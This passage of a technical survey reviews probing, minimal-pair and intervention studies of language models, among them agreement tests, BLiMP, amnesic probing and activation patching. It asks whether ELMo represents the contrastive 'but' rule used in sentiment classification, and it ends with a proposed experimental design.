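The evidence on conjunctions hasn't been tested with these controls. Liu and colleagues' probe for the words that a conjunction joins scored only 38.7 on the first LSTM layer, and an untrained LSTM might account for some of its gain over layer 0. The choice of labels may partly explain the low score. Lee and colleagues describe a network that learned the board game Othello from records of play. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were right 62 to 75 per cent of the time, but probes for whether it held the current player's piece or the opponent's reached 99 per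 cent. ELMo might similarly have a clearer representation of which clause carries the speaker's point than of which words belong to each side of the conjunction.

Any probe for "but" also needs to be run on an untrained network. If a probe could tell "but" from "and" using ELMo's vector for a later word, that wouldn't be enough to show that ELMo tracks contrast. A probe on an untrained LSTM could probably do the same, because untrained networks preserve the identity of nearby words better than anything else.

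## Evidence from sentence pairs: agreement, negation and connectives

A probe can learn part of the answer from its own training data. Tests with sentence pairs avoid this problem because they use the language model's own predictions and need no extra training. Each test item is a minimal pair: two sentences that differ in one respect, only one of which is acceptable. The model passes if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. For a model that reads from left to right, the log probability of a sentence is the sum of the log probabilities of its words, each predicted from the words before it.

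The probability of a single sentence is a poor guide to whether it is grammatical, because probability also depends on length, subject matter and how common the words are. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "The key to the cabinets are on the table", which is ungrammatical but almost certainly more probable than a correct sentence about a key too rusty to fit its keyhole. Most of these other influences cancel out in a minimal pair.

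ELMo's forward and backward halves are both language models, so researchers could test either one with sentence pairs. But the main studies of sentence pairs used other LSTMs, so their results apply to ELMo only by analogy.

### Agreement in LSTM language models

In *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) started with agreement between English verbs and their subjects. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb agrees with "keys", although "cabinet" is nearer. They used the term "attractor" for a noun like "cabinet" that stands between the subject and verb and differs from the subject in number. A model that always makes the verb agree with the nearest noun gets such sentences wrong.

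Most of the 1.35 million Wikipedia sentences were easy. A network given only the nouns before the verb predicted the verb's number correctly about 95 per cent of the time. An LSTM given all the words, and trained on examples labelled singular or plural, was wrong in 0.83 per cent of cases, but its error rate rose to 17.6 per cent when four attractors came before the verb. An LSTM trained only to predict the next word was wrong in 6.78 per cent of cases overall and did worse than chance on the hardest ones.

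That language model was tiny, so Linzen and colleagues also tested a very large one from Google, with two layers of 8,192 units and a billion words of training text. Its error rate on sentences with one attractor was 28.5 per cent, only slightly better than the small model's 32.6 per cent. Of the models in these early tests, Google's is the most similar to ELMo. Peters and colleagues halved the dimensions of its design and trained ELMo on the same corpus. Linzen and colleagues concluded that an LSTM needs more direct supervision than word prediction to learn agreement.

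Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, generated about 350,000 pairs from templates, since difficult sentences are rare in ordinary text. Their LSTM had two layers of 650 units and learned from 90 million words of Wikipedia. A second version also learned to predict supertags, which are detailed grammatical labels. These are some of the accuracies, in per cent, with the correct verb first:

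| Agreement | Example | LSTM | LSTM with supertags | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The author laughs/laugh | 94 | 100 | 96 |
| Between joined verbs, far apart | The manager writes in a journal … and likes/like to watch television shows | 61 | 81 | 82 |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The farmer near the parents smiles/smile | 57 | 69 | 85 |
| Across a relative clause | The farmer that the parents love swims/swim | 50 | 57 | 85 |

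The LSTM does well when subject and verb are adjacent, but its average accuracy falls to chance when a relative clause separates them. In sentences like "The authors that the minister likes laugh", it gave the correct verb the higher probability only 18 per cent of the time. This is well below chance, so it was systematically matching the verb to the nearer noun.

Part of this weakness came from the training. *Scalable Syntax-Aware Language Models Using Knowledge Distillation* (2019) describes an LSTM with the same number of units and 32 per cent lower perplexity. It matched or beat people on 7 of the 15 constructions and did better overall than Marvin and Linzen's model with supertags. So an LSTM can learn a good deal about agreement from word prediction. But its accuracy on some constructions varied widely between training runs with almost the same perplexity, so we can't infer ELMo's score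 from its perplexity or from another LSTM's score.

BERT did better still on the same kind of test. *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities* (2019) reports about 84 per cent on agreement across clauses like "that love the skater", compared with 56 for Marvin and Linzen's LSTM and 88 for people. However, BERT could also use the words after the verb, and the two test sets were not identical.

### From agreement to a wider grammar

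*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, covering twelve areas of English grammar. The sentences were generated from templates with a vocabulary of over 3,000 words. Twenty people judged a sample of pairs from every set, and their majority choice matched the intended answer 96.4 per cent of the time. The table compares three models with individual people, whose accuracy was lower than the majority's. The first model predicts words from counts of five-word sequences.

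| Area | Five-word model | LSTM | GPT-2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve areas | 61.2 | 69.8 | 81.5 | 88.6 |
| Subject and verb | 60.3 | 80.1 | 89.0 | 90.9 |
| Words like "ever" that need negation | 45.5 | 51.7 | 78.9 | 88.1 |
| Quantifiers | 53.5 | 64.5 | 71.3 | 86.6 |
| Limits on forming questions (islands) | 57.2 | 46.6 | 70.6 | 84.9 |

The LSTM handles agreement fairly well but is near chance on negation and on which words a question can be about. Its architecture is probably not the only cause of these weaknesses, because Transformer-XL, an early transformer, scored 69.6 overall. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025) applies the method to many other languages.

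None of these tests included ELMo. The nearest equivalent is the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability. In *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments*, Warstadt, Singh and Bowman (2018) collected its 10,657 example sentences from linguistics publications and trained classifiers to label single sentences acceptable or unacceptable. Some of the classifiers used contextual vectors like ELMo's, but all of them did far worse than people. A classifier can also learn about grammar from the labelled examples, so this test has the same problem as a probe.

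BLiMP has no pairs for "but" either. Replacing "but" with "and" usually leaves a sentence grammatical, so the two versions don't give the contrast between a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence that a pair needs. A good score on BLiMP would show that a model has learned much of the syntax around a conjunction, but not that it has learned what the conjunction means.

### Do probe scores predict success on pairs?

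If a language model uses the parse tree that a probe finds in its states, models with more accurate trees should do better on sentence pairs. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, 2025) tested this on 32 transformers with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained three syntactic probes on each model: Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, a variant that can only rotate and rescale the states, and a probe that identifies each word's head. They then compared the probes' accuracy on BLiMP's acceptable sentences with the model's accuracy on BLiMP's sentence pairs.

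None of the three probes significantly predicted overall accuracy on BLiMP. Recovering 10 percentage points more of the links with the structural probe went with an accuracy only 1.3 points higher (p = 0.12), and the head-word probe showed no relation to accuracy. Two of the probes significantly predicted accuracy on agreement between words like "themselves" and the nouns they refer to, but no probe did so for any other area of grammar.

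Even a strong correlation would have been ambiguous, because a generally better model may have both clearer syntax in its states and better predictions. Agarwal and colleagues therefore trained a control probe on a task unrelated to sentence structure, which was to recover the distance between two words' static GloVe vectors, using only pairs with the same part of speech. If this probe predicted BLiMP accuracy as well as the syntactic probes did, there would be no reason to credit syntax in particular. The control probe significantly predicted accuracy on irregular verb forms such as "broke" and "broken", though its task has no obvious connection to them. The one positive result for the syntactic probes may be a similar coincidence.

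They also looked at individual pairs in four difficult sets. Each pair has a key link in the tree, such as the one between subject and verb. In three of the sets, for most models, finding this link matched success on the pair in only 40 to 60 per cent of cases. A match means that the probe and the model were both right or both wrong. Suppose the probe finds the link in 70 per cent of sentences and the model passes 60 per cent of pairs, with no connection between the two. They would still match in

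$$0.7\times0.6+0.3\times0.4=0.54$$

or 54 per cent of cases. So the observed figures are about what unrelated results would produce.

The null result across models is less conclusive. With 32 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.35 to be statistically significant. The published figures for the structural probe imply a correlation of about 0.28, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from zero to above 0.5, so the study does not rule out a moderate relation. The evidence from individual pairs is harder to dismiss, but it covers only a few constructions.

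The structural probe recovers 77 per cent of links from ELMo's first layer, but we can't infer from this how ELMo would score on BLiMP. That isn't evidence that ELMo lacks syntax or doesn't use it. Agarwal and colleagues tested only transformers, and they did not alter the models' internal states to see what the models rely on. A model may also use syntax in a form that these three probes can't detect.

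### Grammaticality in the internal states

A model's internal states may also contain more information than its output probabilities show. Two studies from 2026 tested whether these states encode a sentence's grammaticality, rather than its parse tree.

Wang and colleagues took 50,000 ordinary sentences and damaged a copy of each by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They trained a linear probe to tell the originals from the damaged copies, using the state at the sentence's last token in six language models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The probe separated acceptable from unacceptable sentences in BLiMP and in the acceptability corpus better than the models' own probabilities did, although it was trained on much cruder errors.

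To check whether the probe was only tracking probability, a control test used pairs in which both sentences are grammatical but one describes a less plausible event. Probability did better than the probe on these pairs. The two scores correlated only modestly, between 0.09 and 0.47 depending on the model and the test, and adding probability to the probe's input brought no consistent improvement. However, the two are not completely separate, because another probe could recover over half of the variation in probability from the same states.

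Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, used a simpler probe on 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. They averaged the states of grammatical sentences and the states of ungrammatical ones, and took the difference:

$$\theta=\mu_{\text{grammatical}}-\mu_{\text{ungrammatical}}$$

After centring the states, the probe classifies a sentence as grammatical if its state $x$ points towards the grammatical side ($\theta^{\top}x>0$). The probe learns only the two averages.

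Li and Kim tested the influence of probability more directly by building training sets in which the grammatical sentences were improbable and the ungrammatical ones probable. A probe that relied on probability would have learned the wrong direction and failed on new sentences, but average accuracy fell by at most 3.19 percentage points in any model. They also removed from $\theta$ the directions associated with plausibility, truth and similar properties, which made little difference.

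The signal is weaker than these controls might suggest. The English probes averaged about 67 per cent accuracy in the five models with the clearest signal, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Results also depended heavily on model size. A probe trained on examples from linguistics literature succeeded on 94 per cent of BLiMP's sets in the largest model and 13 per cent in the smallest. ELMo has fewer than 100 million parameters, so its signal would probably be relatively weak.

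These findings are compatible with those of Agarwal and colleagues. A model's states can separate good sentences from bad ones without containing a parse tree that a linear probe can extract, and neither 2026 study shows that a model uses the separation when it predicts words. The findings do affect how we interpret pair tests of ELMo, because a sentiment classifier receives ELMo's states rather than its word probabilities and so could use information that a pair test would miss.

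### Negation

To classify sentiment, a model has to identify what "not" applies to. In the running example, "the casting was not bad but the movie was awful", it applies to "bad" and not to "awful". Words like "ever" and "any" can be used to test this because, to a first approximation, they are acceptable only within the scope of a negation. Marvin and Linzen used pairs like "No authors that the security guards like have ever been famous" and "The authors that no security guards like have ever been famous". Both have "no" before "ever", but in the second, "no" is inside the relative clause, so "ever" is outside its scope.

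People chose correctly 81 per cent of the time and the LSTM only 41. On the simple pair "No students have ever lived here" and "Most students have ever lived here", people scored 98 and the LSTM 40. The low scores don't prove that the LSTM was insensitive to negation, because "most students" is a more common phrase than "no students". Here is how the sums might work out, with invented log probabilities:

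| First word | First word's log probability | "ever" | All other words | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | −6.0 | −3.0 | −9.0 | −18.0 |
| Most | −4.5 | −4.0 | −9.0 | −17.5 |

The model gives "ever" nearly three times the probability after "no" that it gives after "most", yet it fails the pair because it gives "most" a higher probability as the first word. Marvin and Linzen saw signs of this in their LSTM's word-by-word probabilities. A model that counts five-word sequences got 6 per cent of the simple pairs right, which also suggests that word frequency distorted the test.

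BLiMP includes pairs with less of this problem, such as "The truck has clearly tipped over" and "The truck has ever tipped over". The LSTM still scored only 51.7 per cent in this area, while GPT-2 scored 78.9 per cent, which shows how much language models had already improved by the end of 2019. The poor results therefore apply to LSTMs of ELMo's generation, and it would be a mistake to extend them to current models.

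Knowing where "ever" can appear is different from knowing how "not" changes a statement's meaning. Kassner and Schütze (2020), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, tested several models, including ELMo, on negation. They compared the models' predictions for the missing word in statements like "Birds can fly" and "Birds cannot fly", and found that the models largely failed to distinguish the two. A sentiment classifier built on such a model can still handle "not bad" correctly, because it can learn from labeled examples how "not" changes an opinion.

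There is some evidence that the training task matters in this way. For *Probing What Different NLP Tasks Teach Machines about Function Word Comprehension*, Kim, Patel and colleagues (2019) altered sentences from existing data sets to make nine tests of words such as prepositions, conjunctions and negations, and compared sentence encoders pretrained on different tasks. Supertagging gave the best average score and language modelling also did well, but no task was best on every test. Training encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another helped particularly with negation.

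LSTMs make good use of some function words as signs of structure. In Linzen and colleagues' experiments, the LSTM trained on verb number made errors in 9.9 per cent of sentences with one attractor and a relative clause introduced by a word like "that", and in 25 per cent when the clause had no such word. An LSTM could likewise use "but" as a sign that a new clause is starting, without representing the contrast.

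### Inferring something from "but"

The most direct test of contrast comes from Brubaker, Sheffield and colleagues (2025), in *WUGNECTIVES*. Earlier tests mostly had models predict the connective from the two statements it joins, which a model can often do from knowledge of the world. Brubaker and colleagues reversed the task, giving the connective and asking what follows about something unfamiliar. They used invented words, so that a model couldn't already know the answer:

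| Statement | Are wugs leafy vegetables? | Answer if we ignore the connective |
|---|---|---|
| Because I love leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes | Yes | Yes |
| Because I hate leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes | No | No |
| Although I love leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes | No | Yes |
| Although I hate leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes | Yes | No |

The last two statements are concessions, in which one part raises an expectation and the other denies it. In the last one, "although" indicates that hating leafy vegetables should have counted against preferring wugs. It would do so only if wugs are leafy vegetables, so they must be. "But" supports the same inference in "I hate leafy vegetables, but I prefer wugs to daxes".

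The study tested 17 open models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on 41 connectives, using 740 statements in 12 phrasings each. On causal connectives like "because", 13 of the 17 beat chance by at least 5 percentage points. On concessive connectives like "but", every model was at chance. A model trained to reason step by step was the best on the other kinds of connective and reached 82 per cent on those that introduce an example, but it did no better than the others on concessive ones.

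Rarity doesn't seem to be the cause, since Brubaker and colleagues found no significant correlation between a connective's frequency in a large text collection and the models' accuracy on it. The invented words weren't the only difficulty either. When real words replaced them, as in "Because I love fruits, I prefer mangos to kale", scores rose with model size for every kind of connective, but least for concessions.

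A model could score 50 per cent in several ways. As the table shows, a model that ignored the connective would get every causal statement right and every concession wrong. A model that always answered "yes" would get half of each right. Some models fell below chance when "although" or "even though" opened the statement, which suggests that ignoring the connective was part of the problem. The items also depend on words like "prefer" and "hate", and on the most natural reading of each statement, so a model that understood the connective could still answer wrongly. The study tested no model larger than 14 billion parameters, so it doesn't show how the leading models of 2026 would do.

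These failures are compatible with the high accuracy of sentiment classifiers on A-but-B sentences. To apply the but-rule, a classifier only has to find "but" and judge the sentiment of the words after it, such as "the movie was awful". It doesn't have to work out which expectation clause A raised or why clause B denies it. The sentiment labels also provide hundreds of examples of the rule, while the models in *WUGNECTIVES* had to reach a conclusion that appears nowhere in the statement. A failure there is therefore not evidence that ELMo lacks the but-rule, nor is success on reviews evidence that it represents concession.

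An invented word would also separate the two abilities in film reviews. In "the film is glorf but dull", the but-rule gives a negative label, so a classifier doesn't need to know what "glorf" means. In "the film is dull but glorf", the rule alone can't give a label, because the sentiment of clause B is unknown. A reader who understands the contrast will guess that "glorf" is praise here, but criticism in "the film is dull and glorf". If a classifier with frozen ELMo vectors also shifted its prediction towards negative when "and" replaced "but", it would be responding to the contrast between the clauses as well as to the words in clause B.

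## Evidence from intervention: changing the input or the representation

Even if a probe can tell from ELMo's vector for "awful" that the word comes after a "but", the sentiment classifier may still get its answer from "awful" alone. To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, we have to change that information and see whether the output changes. Attribution methods that delete words are a crude way to do this, because most of the altered sentences are not well-formed English. Other researchers have made more controlled changes, mostly to a network's internal states.

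An LSTM can encode information needed for the right answer and still give a wrong one. *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018) describes a bidirectional LSTM that learned to fill in missing Basque suffixes. When it predicted the wrong suffix, probes could still recover from its states most of the information needed for the right one.

Gagne and Dayan (2023), in *The Inner Sentiments of a Thought*, ran two million Reddit sentences through GPT-2 and trained small models to predict, from its internal state at each word, how positive or negative the finished sentence would be. At "but", the prediction often became the opposite of what the earlier words had suggested, so GPT-2's state at that word contains information about a coming reversal. They didn't alter that state, however, so their result doesn't show whether GPT-2 uses the information to predict the next words.

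### Correcting an LSTM's states

The first intervention on a network like ELMo concerned subject-verb agreement. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) used an LSTM language model with two layers of 650 units each, which resembles ELMo's forward half but is smaller. They trained probes to predict from the model's states whether the main verb should be singular or plural. When the model went on to choose the wrong verb form, the probes were already less accurate at the subject, before any misleading noun had appeared.

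They therefore intervened at the subject. They stopped the LSTM there, measured the probe's error $E$ against the correct answer, and moved the state $h$ a small step in the direction that reduced the error:

$$h'=h-\eta\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial h}$$

The intervention used a step size $\eta$ of 0.5 and changed the LSTM's memory cells in the same way. The LSTM then read the rest of the sentence normally. In "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests", the original scores were −5.75 for "suggests" and −5.70 for "suggest", so the wrong verb scored slightly higher. After the intervention, the scores were −5.69 and −6.44. The scores of the other words hardly changed.

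Accuracy rose from 78.1 to 85.4 per cent on ordinary sentences and from 70.7 to 75.6 per cent on versions with randomly substituted words. The second gain is better evidence because it amounts to 18 of 369 sentences, while the first amounts to only three of 41.

The experiment by Giulianelli and colleagues shows that the probe had found information that affects the LSTM's choice of verb several words later. If the probe had relied on an accidental pattern in the states, changing the states along that pattern should have made little difference. The LSTM didn't become better at agreement by itself, because the researchers supplied the correct answer. The experiment also doesn't show how much the LSTM relies on the information the probe had found when nobody intervenes.

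### Switching off single units

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, tested which units the same LSTM relies on for agreement by setting each of its 1,300 units to zero, one at a time, and measuring accuracy again. Two units stood out. Removing unit 776 hurt accuracy only for plural subjects, with a fall from 92.0 to 48.0 per cent on sentences like "the boys near the car greet the guy". Removing unit 988 hurt accuracy only for singular subjects, with a fall from 87.2 to 54.2 per cent on sentences like "the boy near the cars greets the guy".

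To see how these units keep the subject's number while the LSTM reads another noun, we need the rule by which an LSTM updates a memory cell $c$:

$$c_t=f_t\,c_{t-1}+i_t\,\tilde c_t$$

Here $\tilde c_t$ is the new content, the forget gate $f_t$ sets how much old content to keep, and the input gate $i_t$ sets how much new content to add. When $f_t$ is near 1 and $i_t$ is near 0, the cell keeps its old content and adds almost nothing from the new word. Lakretz and colleagues found another unit, 1150, that stays active from the subject to the main verb. Its connections push the number units' forget gates towards 1 and their input gates towards 0, which helps keep "car" or "cars" from overwriting the stored number.

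An LSTM could implement part of the but-rule in a similar way. One unit could accumulate the sentiment of the words so far, and another could push the first unit's forget gate to 0 at "but". The first unit's value at "awful" would then reflect clause B alone. Switching off single units might not reveal such a mechanism, though. No single unit was essential for agreement in short sentences like "the boy greets the guy", because other units also store the number of the latest noun. Accuracy on the easier sentences fell significantly only when Lakretz and colleagues switched off a group of ten or twelve units.

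### Removing a property from BERT

Removing a property from all units at once avoids this problem. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this using a method called iterative nullspace projection. It starts by training a linear probe for the property, which gives a direction $w$ in the space of states. It then subtracts from every state the part that lies along that direction:

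$$\tilde h=h-\frac{h\cdot w}{\|w\|^2}\,w$$

If $h$ is (2, 1) and the probe's weight vector $w$ is (1, 1), removing the part of $h$ that lies along $w$ leaves (0.5, −0.5), which scores zero on the probe. A new probe may still find the property in another direction, so the method repeats the training and removal until a linear probe does no better than always guessing the most common label.

Elazar and colleagues applied this to BERT's states just before the step that predicts words. In their main test BERT could see the word it had to predict, so its accuracy started at 94 per cent. To check that any damage came from the property itself, they also removed an equal number of random directions. All figures except the number of directions are percentages:

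| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
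| End of phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe could find phrase boundaries far more accurately than chance, but removing that information from the representation did not hurt the model's performance. Elazar and colleagues concluded that a probe's accuracy doesn't show how important a property is to the model. Across the six properties, the correlation between accuracy and importance was 0.085. With only six properties, however, even a correlation of 0.8 would not have been significant, so the phrase-boundary result is better evidence for their conclusion.

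This result matters for "but" because a classifier has to identify where clause B begins. The result is less clear-cut when BERT predicts a hidden word, the task it was trained on. Removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy on that task from 57.7 to 56.2 per cent, while removing random directions lowered it by only 0.4 points. BERT may therefore make some use of phrase boundaries. Its earlier layers could also have used them before Elazar and colleagues intervened. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out that unchanged performance doesn't prove that a model doesn't use a property, because the model may have a second copy of the information elsewhere.

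The large drops in the table have a different problem. BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions leaves only 30. Elazar and colleagues checked for this by giving the model the correct labels back and retraining its last step. Accuracy recovered to at least 92 per cent for every property except grammatical relations, where it reached only 74, evidently because the removal had destroyed other information too.

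Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three of the properties. Random removal lowered accuracy more than targeted removal for both grammatical relations and fine-grained parts of speech, so the original method gave no evidence that BERT uses either. They then tried a gentler method that removes only one direction per label, the difference between the average state for that label and the average for all the others. Accuracy fell from 94.1 to 79.5 per cent for grammatical relations and to 65.4 per cent for fine-grained parts of speech, while random removal lowered it by less than 0.3 points. BERT does seem to use both properties, but the effect is much smaller than the original figures suggested. They did not retest phrase boundaries.

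Even a gentle method depends on finding the right direction. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) reports that probes gave weight to features other than the intended one, even in a setup designed to favour them. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) used separate probes to measure how completely an intervention changed its target and how little it changed other properties. The paper calls the second measure selectivity, but it differs from the selectivity used with control tasks. In tests on BERT, no method did well on both measures at every layer, but changing a property to another value, such as singular to plural, was far more reliable than erasing it. For the but-rule, this favours replacing "but" with another conjunction over trying to erase all trace of it.

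### Where later models store sentiment

In activation patching, researchers run a model on two inputs and copy part of its internal state from one run into the other to change a property's value. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) used this method in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* to test whether transformers represent sentiment along a single direction. They looked for the direction using template sentences about films, such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it", and then tested it on phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. For 460 pairs of phrases, they swapped only the part of the state along that direction.

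The results depended heavily on how Tigges and colleagues had found the sentiment direction. The exchange reversed the predicted sentiment 53.5 per cent of the time with a direction trained specifically to change the model's output, 17.4 per cent with the difference between the average positive and average negative states, and 0.6 per cent with a random direction. Sentiment directions clearly affect the output, but Tigges and colleagues warn that the trained one may overfit or push the model into states it would never reach by itself.

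They also found that the model represents much of this information at punctuation. They tested Pythia-2.8B, a transformer language model, on comma-containing sentences it had already classified correctly, so its accuracy started at 100 per cent. Removing the sentiment direction at every word lowered accuracy to 62 per cent, and removing it only at commas lowered accuracy to 82 per cent. Guessing would score 50 per cent, so removing the direction at commas alone eliminated 36 per cent of the model's accuracy above chance.

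A comma often comes just before "but", so a transformer might store its assessment of clause A there and give it less weight after processing the conjunction. ELMo can't attend to an earlier comma, but any information its forward LSTM has about clause A when it reaches "but" must be in its state at the previous word or comma.

### One mechanism or several?

A model that has a mechanism for "but" may or may not use it for "although" or "yet". *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (Kumon and Yanaka, 2026) studied whether other constructions share mechanisms. One group contained sentences with a missing phrase, such as "The man knows who the teacher liked", where "liked" has no object after it. If "that" replaced "who", the sentence would need an object such as "her". Patching showed that Pythia-1B handles seven constructions of this kind largely through the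 same few attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between words. Strengthening three of these heads improved or maintained accuracy on the corresponding BLiMP sentence pairs.

The other group tested "any" and "ever" in eight constructions, including negations and questions, and found that the important parts of the model differed between them. A mechanism for "but" might also be specific to that word.

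Patching requires no training, and Kumon and Yanaka found that its results were consistent when they changed the vocabulary and sentence templates. They also trained a direction to change the output, using the same method as Tigges and colleagues. It worked on familiar material but failed to generalise. A trained intervention on "but" would therefore need testing on new words and sentence structures.

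What a patch can show also depends on its position. Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, asked four language models how far they agreed with policy statements, then reworded the statements. Adding "not" should reverse a model's answer, and changing active to passive should preserve it. Depending on the model and the type of rewording, between 0 and 27 per cent of the clear answers did not follow this pattern. Huang and colleagues could largely restore the original answers by patching the middle and later layers at the last position of the prompt. But the state there already contains most of what determines the answer, so patching it comes close to copying the answer. As they acknowledge, this doesn't show where the rewording first took effect. For the but-rule, patching at the conjunction would be more informative.

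### A proposed test of the but-rule

In the closest precedent, *Discursive Circuits*, Miao and Kan (2025) gave GPT-2 the beginning "Bob is hungry so" or "Bob is hungry but" and two possible endings, "he goes to the canteen" and "the canteen is closed". By copying activity from the "so" run into the "but" run, they found that about 200 of the model's internal connections were enough to restore around 90 per cent of its preference for the "so" ending. A random set of the same size had almost no effect. But they had fine-tuned GPT-2 on this task, so the mechanism may have come from that training, and the task doesn't involve sentiment.

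None of these intervention studies used ELMo, though other studies may have. The following design is a proposal.

Swapping the clauses and replacing "but" with "and" gives four versions of the running example. Suppose that "the casting was not bad" scores +1 and "the movie was awful" scores −3. Under the but-rule, the clause after "but" determines the sentiment, and we can assume that the two scores add up when the conjunction is "and". A program that counts words might score "bad" as −1 and "awful" as −3 and ignore everything else. A third classifier might always follow the last clause, whatever the conjunction.

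| Sentence | But-rule | Word counting | Last clause always decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| The casting was not bad but the movie was awful | −3 | −4 | −3 |
| The movie was awful but the casting was not bad | +1 | −4 | +1 |
| The casting was not bad and the movie was awful | −2 | −4 | −3 |
| The movie was awful and the casting was not bad | −2 | −4 | +1 |

Swapping the clauses rules out word counting but can't separate the but-rule from a habit of following the last clause. For that we need to know whether the order matters more with "but" than with "and". Let $s$ be the classifier's score for a sentence, A the clause about the casting and B the clause about the movie. Then

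$$I=\big[s(\text{B but A})-s(\text{A but B})\big]-\big[s(\text{B and A})-s(\text{A and B})\big]$$

is 4 under the but-rule and 0 under both alternatives.

The running example isn't ideal for this. A film matters more than its casting, so many readers would still take "the movie was awful but the casting was not bad" as a negative review. It would be better to use two aspects of similar importance, such as the acting and the script, and to have people judge all four versions. Pronouns also have to make sense in either order.

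The same CNN classifier should be used in every case, with vectors from frozen ELMo, word2vec or an untrained LSTM. If every opinion word is at least five words from the conjunction, no CNN window can contain both, so $I$ should be close to zero with word2vec. A large value with ELMo would have to come from its contextual vectors, and comparison with the untrained LSTM would show whether that value depends on ELMo's training.

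Next, we can take the "but" and "and" versions of a sentence and swap ELMo's states at the conjunction. Copying the complete forward state at "but" into the "and" version makes every later forward state match the "but" version, because an LSTM has no other record of earlier words. The swap is still useful because "but" can affect the classifier through the conjunction's own vector, the forward halves of the vectors after it, and the backward halves of the vectors before it. We can swap each of these separately.

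The sentence "the movie was awful and the casting was not bad" scores −2 under the but-rule. If ELMo marks the clause after "but" as decisive, inserting the forward halves from the "but" version should move the score towards +1. If it marks the clause before "but" as overridden, inserting the backward halves should have that effect. If only the conjunction's own vector has an effect, the classifier is responding to the word "but" and not to any mark on the clauses. If the score depends only on word counts, none of these exchanges should change it.

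We could look for a general representation of contrast by averaging the difference between the "but" and "and" states over many sentences, then adding this average to the state at "and" in new sentences. Random changes of the same size would serve as a control. The new sentences should use different words and structures, and some should use "yet" instead of "but". Sentences like "not only dull but endless" would test whether the model has also learned the exceptions to the rule.
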